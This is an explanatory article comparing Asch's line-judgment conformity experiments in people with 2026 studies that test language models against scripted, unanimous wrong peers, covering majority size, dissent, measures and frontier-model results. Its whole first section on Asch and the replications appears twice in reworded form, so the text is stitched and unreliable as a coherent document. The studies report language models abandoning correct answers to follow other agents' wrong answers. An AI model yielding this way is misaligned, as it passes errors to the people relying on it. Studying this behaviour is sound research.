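# How majority size, dissent and peer identity affect conformity in language models

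## Asch's experiments and what they found in people

Conformity, in social psychology, means a change in someone's answer or behaviour towards that of a group. Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, ran the best-known experiments on it around 1950. He put a student in a room with several others who had secretly agreed to give a wrong answer, and counted how often the student gave it too. Researchers now run versions of this experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers write the answers of invented peers into the prompt (the text the model receives), ask a question that the model gets right when no peers appear, and check whether its answer changes. As psychologists did with people, they vary how many peers are wrong, whether one of them disagrees with the rest, and who the peers are supposed to be. The results are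 usually compared with Asch's figures, which are less uniform than textbooks suggest.

### The line-judgment task

In the typical earlier study of "suggestion", subjects gave an opinion, learned some time later what authorities or large groups of their peers supposedly thought, and gave their opinion again, which many of them changed. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, was suspicious of how easily these studies succeeded, since the subjects may have been telling the experimenter what they thought he wanted to hear. His own task had an obvious answer, so a subject who agreed with the group when it was wrong had to contradict what he saw.

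In Asch's experiments, an experimenter showed two large white cards to seven to nine male college students in a classroom. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three, one the same length as the first and two that differed from it by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Each student in turn said aloud which line matched. All but one of them were confederates, people who posed as participants but followed the experimenter's instructions. The real subject sat at or near the end of the row, so he heard most or all of the others' answers before giving his own. Everyone agreed for the first two rounds, but in the third the confederates all named the same wrong line.

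A session has 18 trials. The confederates answer wrongly on 12 of them, called the critical trials, and correctly on the other six to keep the subject from suspecting collusion. A few subjects became suspicious anyway, and Asch stopped those sessions and threw out the results. In his 1956 monograph on the experiments, Asch stressed that the subject always had to speak publicly, just after a group of equals had stated a wrong judgment. Nobody argues with the subject or offers him anything for agreeing, so all the pressure comes from hearing the others' answers and having to give his own in front of them.

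The task is too easy for its difficulty to explain many mistakes. According to the 1955 article, people who match the lines with no group opposing them make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a Simply Psychology teaching page, lists 37 people in the control condition.

### Why sources give 32, 33 or 37 per cent

Asch reported his first results in a 1951 chapter, which appeared again a year later as Asch (1952), *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments*. A Lithuanian journal published an abridged translation under the Lithuanian spelling of his name, Ašas (2024), *Grupės įtaiga asmens sprendimams*. In the translation, the 50 subjects in the main experiment gave wrong answers on 32 per cent of the critical trials. Asch also refers to "a third" of all judgments in the same passage, which is probably where the 33 per cent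 in many summaries comes from. The 37 per cent comes from a larger series described in Asch's 1955 article, in which 123 students from three colleges other than Swarthmore went along with the majority in 36.8 per cent of their choices.

Two samples and rounding therefore account for all three figures. Secondary sources often pair the percentage from one sample with the size of the other. *Conformity*, a teaching chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues on the experiments and their replications, gives 32 per cent as the figure for the 123 students. The gap between 32 and 37 per cent is probably due to chance. Individual subjects ranged from never yielding to yielding almost every time, and with that much variation, samples of 50 and 123 people can easily differ by five points.

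The rates also depend slightly on what counts as an error. In the 1951 chapter, Asch counted both answers that matched the majority's and answers that only leaned toward it. Subjects chose among three lines, so when the majority picked the most extreme one, a subject could choose a line between that and the correct one, and many did. The figures are therefore error rates on the critical trials, and counting only exact agreement with the majority would give lower rates.

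### Does the effect replicate?

Franzen and Mader published a close replication in 2023, which Adetula and colleagues summarise. The Swiss team recruited 210 participants and seated each with five confederates, always in the fifth of six places, so that four wrong answers came before the participant's own. Each participant made ten line judgments. Those who received only a flat fee erred 33 per cent of the time, almost the same as Asch's figure from seventy years earlier. A second group earned an extra Swiss franc for each correct line and erred 25 per cent of the time. Franzen and Mader also asked for opinions on political questions and found 38 per cent conformity.

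According to Simply Psychology, however, Perrin and Spencer found almost no conformity in Britain in 1980. A single replication can fail for reasons specific to its setting, so the pooled evidence is more useful. The standard source is Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis, which statistically combined 133 studies that used Asch's line task. Adetula and colleagues report that it found more conformity in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones, and that the effect had shrunk over the decades.

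I would put less weight on the decline than textbooks do.

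## Asch's experiments and what they found in people

Conformity means a change in someone's answer or behaviour towards that of a group. In the best-known experiments on it, from around 1950, Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, put a student in a room with several others who had secretly agreed to give a wrong answer, and counted how often the student gave it too. Researchers now run versions of this experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers write the answers of invented peers into the prompt (the text the model receives), ask a question that the model gets right when no peers appear, and see whether it switches. They vary what psychologists varied in people: how many peers are wrong, whether one of them dissents, and who the peers are said to be. The results are usually compared with Asch's figures, which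 vary more than textbook accounts suggest.

### The line-judgment task

In the typical earlier study of "suggestion", subjects gave an opinion, learned some time later what authorities or large groups of their peers supposedly thought, and gave their opinion again. Many changed their opinion. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) was suspicious of how easily these studies got their results, since the subjects may have been telling the experimenter what they thought he wanted to hear. His own task had an answer that anyone could see, so a subject who agreed with the group when it was wrong had to contradict what he saw.

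In Asch's experiments, seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and compared lines on two large white cards. One card had a single vertical line. The other had three, one the same length as the first and two that differed from it by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Each student in turn said aloud which line matched. All but one were confederates, who posed as participants but followed the experimenter's instructions. The real subject sat at or near the end of the row, so he answered after most or all of the others. Everyone agreed for the first two rounds, but in the third the confederates all named the same wrong line.

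Each session had 18 trials. On 12 of them, the critical trials, the confederates answered wrongly. They answered correctly on the other six to keep the subject from suspecting collusion. A few subjects became suspicious anyway, and Asch stopped those sessions and discarded the results. In his 1956 monograph, Asch stressed that the subject always had to speak publicly, just after a group of equals had stated a wrong judgment. Nobody argued with him or offered him anything for agreeing. All the pressure came from hearing the others' answers and having to give his own in front of them.

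Mistakes need explaining because the task is easy. People who match these lines without a group against them err less than 1 per cent of the time, according to the 1955 article. The control condition had 37 people, according to *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a teaching page from Simply Psychology.

### Why sources give 32, 33 or 37 per cent

Asch reported his first results in a 1951 chapter, which appeared again as Asch (1952), *Effects of Group Pressure upon the Modification and Distortion of Judgments*. An abridged Lithuanian translation is listed under the Lithuanian spelling of his name as Ašas (2024), *Grupės įtaiga asmens sprendimams*. *Grupės įtaiga asmens sprendimams* reports that the 50 subjects in the main experiment gave wrong answers on 32 per cent of the critical trials. The same passage also mentions a third of all judgments, which is probably the source of the 33 per cent in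 many summaries. In his 1955 article, Asch described a larger series, in which 123 students from three colleges other than Swarthmore went along with the majority in 36.8 per cent of their choices.

Two samples and rounding account for all three figures. Secondary sources sometimes mix up the samples. *Conformity*, a teaching chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues on the experiments and their replications, attaches the 32 per cent to the 123 students. The gap between 32 and 37 per cent is probably due to chance. Individual subjects ranged from never yielding to yielding almost every time, and with that much variation, samples of 50 and 123 people can easily differ by five percentage points.

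The measured rate of conformity also depends slightly on what counts as an error. In the 1951 chapter, Asch counted both answers that matched the majority's and answers that only moved toward it. When the majority chose the most extreme of the three lines, a subject could compromise by choosing the line between that one and the correct one. Counting only exact matches would give a somewhat lower figure in such cases.

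### Replications

Franzen and Mader published a close replication in 2023, which Adetula and colleagues summarise. Each of the 210 participants made ten line judgments in a group with five confederates, four of whom always answered before the participant. Participants who received no reward for accuracy erred 33 per cent of the time, almost the same as Asch's figure. A second group, paid one Swiss franc for each correct judgment, erred 25 per cent of the time. Franzen and Mader also asked for opinions on political questions and found 38 per cent conformity.

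In Britain, however, Perrin and Spencer found almost no conformity in 1980, according to Simply Psychology. Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis, the standard source for the pooled evidence, statistically combined 133 studies that used Asch's line task. According to Adetula and colleagues, it found that conformity was higher in collectivist cultures than in individualist ones and had declined over the decades.

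The evidence that conformity has declined over time looks weaker than the evidence for conformity itself. *Group Size and Conformity* (Bond, 2005) took the same collection of studies, added those with a single opponent, and analysed 125 experiments. The date of a study made no significant difference once Bond controlled for culture, majority size and several features of the procedure. Half of the experiments date from 1966 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to recent decades, and 78 per cent took place in the United States. The average effect was large. Subjects under group pressure made more errors than controls by 0.89 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average.

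### Who yielded

Asch's average error rate of 33 per cent came from a mixture of very different people, not from subjects who each gave in about a third of the time. Roughly a quarter of the people in both of his samples never gave in. In the sample of 50, a third went with the majority on half or more of the critical trials, and one man, whom Asch describes at length, did so on 11 out of 12. In the 1955 article Asch noted that those who began independently seldom gave in later, however long the trials went on, and that those who began by complying could rarely stop.

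Asch interviewed every subject afterwards. Some of the independent subjects trusted their eyes; they felt the disagreement strongly but recovered from it. Others became withdrawn and kept to their answers because they felt they ought to act as individuals. A third group came to think that the majority was probably right but kept dissenting because they thought their job was to report what they saw.

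The yielders were just as varied. A few told Asch that the majority's lines had looked right to them, and seemed unaware that the group had influenced them. Most said they had decided that their own perception must be wrong. Some knew which line was correct but gave the wrong answer because they could not bear to look defective to the others. The man who yielded 11 times said that he would probably have answered differently if he had gone first, and that he might have changed his mind if the others had sounded doubtful, "but they answered so confidently". By the middle of the session he had begun to suspect a trick, but he still yielded. All the yielders underestimated how often they had conformed, which is a reason to treat their explanations with some care.

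### The number of opponents

Asch then varied the size of the majority, meaning the number of confederates who all gave the same wrong answer. In the 1955 article Asch printed this series:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on critical trials (%) | 3.6 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 31.2 |

A single opponent has almost no effect on the error rate, two have some effect, and a third more than doubles it. Adding more opponents after that changes the rate little. In Asch's earlier chapter, the pattern is the same, with slightly different numbers. The effect of a single opponent all but disappears, two opponents produce an error rate of 12.8 per cent, three produce the full effect, and majorities of 4, 8 and 16 add nothing noticeable. Study guides such as tutor2u's *Conformity* give an error rate of 3 per cent for a single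 opponent.

According to Bond's reconstruction, Asch thought that conformity levels off once the majority reaches about three people. One or two people who see the line differently may just seem odd, but three who agree seem to show what anybody would see, and a fourth only confirms it. Other psychologists have proposed different curves relating majority size to conformity in people, including some that never level off.

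The evidence that conformity plateaus as the majority grows is weaker than its fame suggests. Asch did not give sample sizes for the 1955 series, so it is unclear whether the rise from 31.8 to 37.1 and the fall back to 31.2 are noise. Bond also found that Asch's publications give inconsistent numbers of confederates. The majority in the main experiment is 7 on one page of the 1951 chapter and 8 on another, and the largest group has 16 members in 1951 but "10–15" in the reprint. Bond speculates that practical trouble in assembling the groups may be the reason.

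Bond counted only 16 studies, across all kinds of task, that varied the size of a unanimous majority against a single person. More than half of them stopped at four opponents, and their findings conflict. In the best-known rival result, Gerard, Wilhelmy and Conolley (1968) found that conformity rose linearly up to seven opponents, but they tested boys with even-numbered majorities and girls with odd-numbered ones, which confounds majority size with sex. The sharp rise up to three opponents in Asch's data is hard to dismiss, but the claim that larger majorities have no further effect is much weaker.

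### Partners, deserters and wrong dissenters

A single person who breaks the majority's unanimity affects conformity far more than several extra opponents do. In the 1951 experiments, Asch told one confederate, always in the fourth seat, to give the correct answer throughout, and errors fell from 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. In another version, he placed two real subjects in the fourth and eighth seats of the same group. Across six such pairs, the error rate was 10.4 per cent. The weaker effect makes sense because a real subject can also give in and stop providing support, and the subject in the fourth seat hears his partner only after answering. In the 1955 article, Asch combined both kinds of partner and wrote that support cut errors to a quarter.

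The drop in errors cannot come from the majority having lost a member, because six opponents produce about as many errors as seven, judging by Asch's own series. Subjects described the partner warmly and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

In one version of the experiment, the subject's partner, a confederate, answered correctly for the first half of the session and then joined the majority. Subjects' errors rose from 5.5 to 28.5 per cent after he switched, nearly the level for people who never had a partner. Asch had expected subjects who had practised defying the group with a partner to continue doing so alone. His 1955 article reports that 18 of 27 subjects made no errors during the six trials with the partner.

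This design mixes the effect of being alone again with the effect of being deserted. To separate them, Asch had the partner leave the room for an appointment with the dean, which he had announced beforehand. Errors still rose after he left, but less than after a desertion. Asch published this comparison as a pair of curves without summary figures, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. It suggests that a partner who joins the majority causes more errors than one who simply leaves, perhaps because he seems to have discovered his mistake.

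Asch also tested the reverse order. When a member of the majority switched to the correct answers late in the session, errors fell to 8.7 per cent. Subjects who had yielded before became much more independent, though they still gave in more often than the others. Asch had the impression that changing course felt to them like a public confession.

All these partners gave the correct answer, so they could have helped by supplying it or just by disagreeing with the majority. Asch tested this with dissenters who were also wrong. In one arrangement the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the other wrong line, which was closer to the truth. According to the 1955 article, this dissenter reduced the majority's effect by about a third, but the 1951 chapter calls the reduction in errors insignificant. Both report that the kind of error changed. With the dissenter present, 75.7 per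 cent of errors were choices of the less wrong line, against 42 per cent when the same majority was unanimous.

Then Asch swapped the roles, so that the majority chose the moderately wrong line and the dissenter the worst one. Errors dropped to 9 per cent, and all of them were moderate. The dissenter reduced errors nearly as much as a truthful partner did, even though nobody adopted his answer. Asch concluded that dissent itself increases independence. The result fits that conclusion well, but the contrast between the two wrong dissenters shows that the content of the dissent also matters, because a moderate dissenter gives a wavering subject a compromise to settle on.

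Later psychologists studied such "social support", and Vernon Allen reviewed their work in 1975. Bond cited Allen and Asch as evidence that a supporter can more or less eliminate conformity, and so left every study with a divided majority out of his analysis of group size.

### Two reasons to agree with a group

The interviews suggest that people yielded for different reasons. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard introduced what became the standard terms for these reasons. Informational influence is the effect of taking other people's answers as evidence about what is true. Normative influence is the effect of wanting to meet other people's expectations, for instance to win their approval or escape ridicule. A subject who thinks "seven people can't all be wrong" is under informational influence, and one who thinks "they'll laugh at me" is under normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that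 normative influence would weaken when a person believes nobody can identify his answer.

Asch's variations suggest that people conformed both because they took others' answers as information and because they did not want to disagree publicly. The majority's effect grew as the situation became less clear, as expected if people rely on others for information. But some subjects yielded even when the lines differed by seven inches, and probably not all of them were honestly unsure. Errors also fell when the subject wrote his answer down while the confederates spoke theirs aloud. Payment reduced conformity in Franzen and Mader's replication, which partly supports the second explanation. A person who sincerely believes the group has no reason to abandon its answer for a franc, so some of those who resisted for money presumably knew the right answer. But the payment may also have made people look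 harder at the lines.

The partner results do not separate the two influences, because a dissenter both shows that the group can be wrong and spares the subject from standing alone.

Bond used his 125 experiments to ask whether the effect of majority size depends on the kind of influence at work. About two thirds of the experiments put the subject face to face with confederates, as Asch did. The rest used a method named after the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, in which subjects sit in separate booths and see false reports of each other's answers. Bond also recorded whether subjects believed that the others would learn their response. Adding up his regression coefficients gives the change in the effect for each further opponent, in standard deviations:

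- face to face, with a public answer: up 0.08
- face to face, with a private answer: down 0.13
- in booths, with a public answer: up 0.04
- in booths, with a private answer: up 0.12

In Asch's own set-up, the pooled studies don't fit a strict plateau. If the relationship is linear, going from three opponents to eight adds 0.4 of a standard deviation, nearly half the average effect of 0.89. The evidence for the private conditions is weaker, because only 15 of the 125 experiments used private answers, and the downward slope is odd enough that it may reflect peculiarities of a few studies. Still, the slope differed significantly between conditions, so there may be no single human curve for majority size.

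In another human design, which none of those 125 experiments used, respondents only learn how other people, no longer present, have answered, sometimes as a single summary figure. Bond expects normative pressure to be even weaker here. This is also the human design closest to a prompt that includes other people's answers. The few results on majority size concern opinions, which have no correct answer. Latané and Davis, with 1,008 students and majorities of up to 12, found that influence kept growing with majority size, but by smaller and smaller steps. Stang ran two such studies in 1976. In the larger, with 300 students, influence rose up to a majority of four and then stayed level up to twelve. In the other, with only 30 students, it rose up to four and then fell at eight.

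## How the experiment becomes a prompt, and how yielding is counted

When researchers turn Asch's experiment into a prompt, the model they test (the subject model) takes the student's place, and invented participants (scripted peers) replace the confederates. Most studies follow roughly the same procedure but count yielding differently, so the same set of replies can give 12 per cent conformity under one definition and 22 per cent under another.

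### One trial, step by step

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, begin by asking the subject model a multiple-choice question with no peers. Its reply is the solo answer. If the solo answer is wrong, they drop the question for that model, since a second wrong answer would show nothing about the peers. If it is right, they ask again in a fresh context, meaning a new prompt with no trace of the first exchange. The new prompt also lists what seven peers answered. An invented example in the same style:

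```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A: Venus
B: Mercury
C: Earth
D: Mars

Answers from earlier participants:
- Participant 1: A
- Participant 2: A
- Participant 3: A
- Participant 4: A
- Participant 5: A
- Participant 6: A
- Participant 7: A

It is your turn. Give only the letter of your answer.
```

The experimenters record whether the model replies with the peers' answer (A), the correct one (B) or a third option (C or D). They discard replies that name no option, which made up 0.1 per cent of replies in this study.

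The two prompts differ only in the peers' answers and the remark about taking a turn, so little else can explain a change. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use prompts that differ more, because only the second one tells the model it is in an experiment with other participants. They therefore ran a control in which the peers answered at random and formed no majority. Adding more of these peers hardly affected the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, while adding unanimous peers lowered it a lot, so the dialogue format alone did not cause the drop.

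Because the context is fresh, the model can't see its solo answer. If it could, it would have an earlier statement to defend or abandon, which Asch's subjects did not have. But researchers must then infer the switch from two separate runs, which can differ even without peers because models normally pick their words partly at random. Soffer and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues avoid this random variation by using greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable answer.

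The example uses answer-only mode, in which the model is told to reply with only a letter. In chain-of-thought mode, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Soffer and colleagues ran their experiments in both modes.

### Scripted peers instead of live models

Soffer and colleagues scripted the peers' answers instead of using other language models as peers, because live peers would be right on some questions and wrong on others, depending on their ability, on chance and on what earlier peers had said. Each subject model would then face a different amount of pressure. If one model yielded more than another, nobody could tell whether it was more conformist or had met a more united group. A script lets the experimenters set the majority size, the wrong answer and the unanimity of the group exactly.

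They also argue that this loses little, because every multi-agent system pastes the other agents' answers into the model's prompt as text. The line "Participant 3: A" is the same input whether a script or another model wrote it, but live models would seldom produce this text. Their answers often include reasons, and seven competent models would rarely agree on Venus. If each erred independently on one question in ten, all seven would give the same wrong answer at most once in ten million questions. Real models share many mistakes, so they agree on wrong answers more often than that, but probably on hard questions, where following the group is more sensible.

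Scripted peers also never react. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show how agents influence one another over several rounds, which limits what it can show about how an error spreads through a group.

### The measures

For each question, let *s* be the solo answer, *c* the answer that all the peers give, and *r* the subject model's reply after seeing it. Zhu and colleagues calculate two shares:

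- conformity level = (questions with *r* = *c*) ÷ (questions tested)
- resistance level = (questions with *r* = *s*) ÷ (questions tested)

The two need not add up to 100 per cent, because some replies match neither. Zhu and colleagues use a factual question only if the model answered it correctly alone. They keep all the opinion questions, because these have no correct answer, and have the peers take a different position from the model's.

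Soffer and colleagues use a single figure:

- conformity rate = (solved questions with *r* = *c*) ÷ (solved questions)

"Solved" means the solo answer was correct. On factual questions this is the same as the conformity level. A switch to a third option counts only in the denominator, whereas Asch counted every error on a critical trial.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, don't wait for the model to change its answer. They show models that can process images a picture with two options, A and B. Before a model outputs a letter, it computes a score for each candidate, called a logit. Bellina and colleagues turn the two logits, *z*, into a probability:

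- *p*(wrong) = exp(*z* of the wrong option) ÷ [exp(*z* of the wrong option) + exp(*z* of the right option)]

The experiment uses only pictures for which the model alone gives the right option a probability of 1. The wrong option's probability therefore starts at zero, and its value after *N* peers is the measure of conformity. Conditions are often compared by the area under the curve of this probability against *N*. The area is convenient but doesn't show the curve's shape. For example, a model that stays at 50 per cent throughout has the same area as one that climbs evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

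The companies behind the most capable models do not always reveal these probabilities. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, estimate them by asking the same question 100 times without peers and 100 times with each number of peers. Their questions ask for the missing word in a sentence, and the peers all choose a word that the model chose less often than its main rival when alone. The measure is the change in that word's share:

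- conformity shift = (share of replies choosing the peers' word with *n* peers) − (share choosing it alone)

This measure can also be negative. One model chose "deserted" over "empty" in 43 per cent of trials when asked alone, but in only 2 per cent when five peers had all said "deserted". A conformity rate can't fall below zero, so it can't show movement away from the group.

The largest possible shift depends on how the model answers without peers. Given "loneliness" and "isolation", GPT-6 Sol chose "isolation" 41 per cent of the time alone and every time with five peers, so its shift of 59 points was the largest possible. Given "alienation" and "isolation", it never chose "isolation" alone and chose it 84 per cent of the time with five peers, which is a larger shift even though the model didn't always yield. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also calculated the total variation distance, which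 is half the sum of the absolute changes in all four options' shares. It was nearly always within two points of the shift, because the models hardly ever chose the other two words.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, use yes/no questions and make the peers right about half the time, at random. They measure how often the reply matches the peers' answer, and report the cases with wrong peers separately:

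- harmful conformity = (questions with wrong peers and *r* = *c*) ÷ (questions with wrong peers)

Bajaj and Tiganj do not remove questions that the model got wrong alone. On a yes/no question, a model that errs alone gives the same answer as wrong peers, so a model that ignores its peers completely still has a harmful conformity equal to its own error rate. On a dataset of moral judgments, the four models were right between 61.7 and 86.7 per cent of the time alone, so the weakest would score about 38 per cent without any peer influence. Comparisons between source labels, the words that say who the peers are, are largely unaffected because every label is tested on the same questions, with the same solo errors. The absolute levels can be interpreted only alongside the solo results, which Bajaj and Tiganj also report.

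### Same replies, different percentages

Suppose a subject model answers 100 questions alone and gets 80 right. After seeing unanimous wrong peers, it switches to their answer on 12 of the 80, switches to a third option on 4, and keeps the correct answer on 64. The conformity rate is 12 ÷ 80, or 15 per cent, the resistance level is 80 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent are third options. Dividing the 12 by all 100 questions instead gives a conformity rate of 12 per cent. Counting every error on the 80 solved questions, as Asch might have, gives 16 ÷ 80, or 20 per cent.

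The other 20 questions also affect the measured rate if they are left in. If the model gives the peers' answer on 10 of them, perhaps because it would have given that answer anyway, it agrees with the peers on 22 of the 100 questions. So a rate of 22 per cent in one study and 15 per cent in another doesn't show that the first model yields more.

Filtering has a weakness, because a model can pass the solo test by luck. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, the smallest models solved on average 48 per cent of the items in a text version of Asch's line task, which has three options. If such a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the three, it knows about 22 per cent of the answers and guesses another 26 per cent correctly. More than half of the items it solved would then be lucky guesses, and a model that abandons a guess isn't giving up something it knew. Asch didn't have this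 problem because people matching the lines alone almost never made mistakes. The stricter filter used by Bellina and colleagues also mostly avoids it.

### Influence that leaves the answer unchanged

Suppose a subject model answering alone gives the right option a probability of 95 per cent and the wrong one 5 per cent. Seven peers then choose the wrong option, which raises its probability to 45 per cent. Under greedy decoding the model still gives the right answer, so the conformity rate counts this as not yielding. Bellina and colleagues would record the 45 per cent probability, and repeated sampling would show a shift of about 40 points. On another question, the peers might raise the wrong option from 48 to 52 per cent. The conformity rate counts this as full conformity, although the probability rose by only 4 points.

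Recording only the top answer can also make a gradual effect look sudden. If the peers' answer starts at a probability of 5 per cent and each peer adds eight percentage points, the recorded answer stays the same with up to five peers and changes with the sixth. Averaging over many questions smooths out these jumps only if the questions start from different probabilities.

Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities of the two answers for one of their models, Llama 3.3 70B, and calculated the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities). On that scale, a rise from 5 to 45 per cent is about as large as one from 45 to 93 per cent.

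The better measure depends on the purpose. Someone using a model with greedy decoding mainly cares about its answer, but someone who wants to know whether the peers had any influence needs the probabilities.

### Design choices that change the result

A model that is confused by the prompt and picks at random will choose the peers' wrong answer half the time with two options, a quarter of the time with four, and a tenth of the time with ten. Two-option designs therefore can't distinguish following the group from confusion. They also rule out Asch's test of a dissenter who gives a different wrong answer from the majority's, because anyone who contradicts a wrong majority on a yes/no question is right. On open-ended trivia and a counting task, which allow more wrong answers, Zhu and colleagues found many replies that were neither correct nor conforming.

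**Answer order.** Language models tend to favour certain letters or positions. If the peers always chose C and the model already favoured C, that preference would look like conformity. Soffer and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters, and Bellina and colleagues randomise which side the correct option is on. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use the same 100 random orders with and without peers, so a position preference alone cannot produce a difference between the two conditions.

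**Item difficulty.** Harder questions produce more conformity in several studies. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between Llama 3 8B's accuracy and its conformity across 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since more of the model's correct answers are guesses in a hard subject. Guessing explains much less in the colour task of Bellina and colleagues, where the model had to be certain of every picture when asked alone. Conformity in that task still correlated almost perfectly with how similar the two colours were.

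The evidence on confidence is less clear. Zhu and colleagues found that models yielded more on questions where they had been less confident when answering alone, while Bellina and colleagues found no consistent effect. I think the null result is weak evidence. Bellina and colleagues measured confidence by the raw logit of the right answer, but a model's probabilities depend on the differences between logits. Their filter had also already removed every picture on which the model was unsure.

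A prompt can list each peer's answer or state how many peers gave it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the list with one sentence stating that all the earlier participants had chosen a certain option, conformity dropped substantially. A list of seven peers repeats the same letter seven times, and repetition can sway a model even when the repeated text isn't attributed to anyone. According to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), experiments on conformity have not held such non-social cues constant. Bajaj and Tiganj always give a count, such as nine experts who all answered "no", so a larger group in their study does not mean more repetition.

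**Bare letters or sentences.** Soffer and colleagues have each peer give only a letter. Zhu and colleagues found that conversational replies such as "I think it is Kings" produced consistently more conformity than bare answers, and confident replies produced more still. Hesitant replies lowered conformity in two model families and raised it in two others. Bellina and colleagues draw their peers' replies at random from ten sentences they call neutral, but a few, such as "It could be A", are closer to hesitant. Their results therefore average over differences in tone that can affect conformity.

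Zhu and colleagues vary the majority size by adding or removing peers, which also changes the length of the prompt. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, keep the number of peers fixed and switch some of them to the correct answer. This keeps the prompt length steady, but each peer who leaves the majority becomes an ally who gives the correct answer. A drop in conformity could therefore come from the smaller majority or from the added allies. Having those peers abstain instead might separate the two effects.

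In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) also let the peers be right. They show each model six peers who are all wrong, all correct or divided, so they can also count the cases where a model corrects a mistake by following the group.

### The main designs compared

Most of the models tested are small or medium-sized open ones, which researchers can run on their own machines. Only Rajasekaran and Vasileiou test the leading commercial models of 2026, and they use just ten sentences.

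| Study | Task | Subject models | Scripted peers | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Factual and opinion questions from six datasets | Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning | 1 to 9 | Conformity and resistance levels |
| Weng and colleagues | Reasoning questions | Several, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B | Majority of 6 by default | Conformity rate, by type of discussion |
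| Bellina and colleagues | Pictures of lines, colours or dots, two options | 12 open models of 3 to 34 billion parameters | Up to 10 | Probability of the wrong option |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | Yes/no questions from three datasets | Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3.1 | 1, 3, 5 or 9, as a count | Agreement with the peers, without a solo filter |
| Soffer and colleagues | Nine tasks: lines drawn in text, knowledge, deduction | 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters | 7 | Conformity rate |
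| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | Ten sentences with a missing word, four options | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon | 1, 2, 5 or 10 | Conformity shift over 100 samples |

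## How yielding changes with the number of wrong peers

Language models usually yield more as the number of unanimous peers grows, but studies disagree about where the increase stops. In the leading commercial models of 2026, yielding increases little after the fifth peer. In many smaller open models, it keeps increasing up to ten peers, the largest number tested. The peers' answer also matters, and in the newest data it matters more than their number.

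### Missing words and frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou wanted a task as trivial for a language model as Asch's line task was for people. They chose sentences with a missing word, because language models learn by predicting words. One of the ten sentences is about Anna, who has studied for weeks and still has a feeling of ____ when she sees the trigonometry problems in her exam.

The subject model first fills the gap 100 times without any options. Any word it writes at least five times counts as one of its own words, and the most frequent is its favourite. All six models favoured "dread" for Anna. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then supplies words that the subject model never wrote. Some are near the favourite in meaning (for most models, "anxiety"), some are somewhat similar ("unease") and some are far from it ("excitement"). Each multiple-choice question pairs two of these words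 and adds two more far words as fillers. The peers all choose the word in the pair that the subject model chose less often when it answered alone.

The peers had the most influence when they chose another of the model's own words. Their word gained 22 percentage points on average with one peer and 49 with ten. The published results for the 36 questions of this kind give the following average shifts, in percentage points:

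| Subject model | Questions | 1 peer | 2 peers | 5 peers | 10 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 | 26 | 57 | 73 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 10 | 21 | 38 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 15 | 42 | 38 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 49 | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 15 | 26 | 36 | 43 |
| All questions | 36 | 22 | 38 | 47 | 49 |

The second peer adds 16 points, the next three add 8 in total, and the last five add 2. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not test three or four peers, so the curve could level off anywhere between two and five. This is compatible with Asch's curve, which levels off at three, but four group sizes are too few to show whether the two curves match.

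A ceiling effect explains little of the levelling-off. With five peers, the models already chose the peers' word every time on at least ten of the 36 questions, so the shift could not grow there. But on the other 26 questions, the average rise between five and ten peers was still only about 3 points, and most of it came from two questions on which Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of yielding kept rising steeply. On one of these, it chose "ruthless" over "wanton" in 5 per cent of trials with five peers and in 39 per cent with ten.

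GPT-6 Sol even seemed to yield less to ten peers than to five. Its shift fell in every type of question that showed a clear shift. When the peers chose a word close in meaning to the favourite, for example, the average shift fell from 37.5 points to 26.5. With only 100 samples per condition, chance can easily move the result for a single question by ten points. An average over ten questions is much steadier, so this drop is probably real, at least for these sentences. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou do not explain it.

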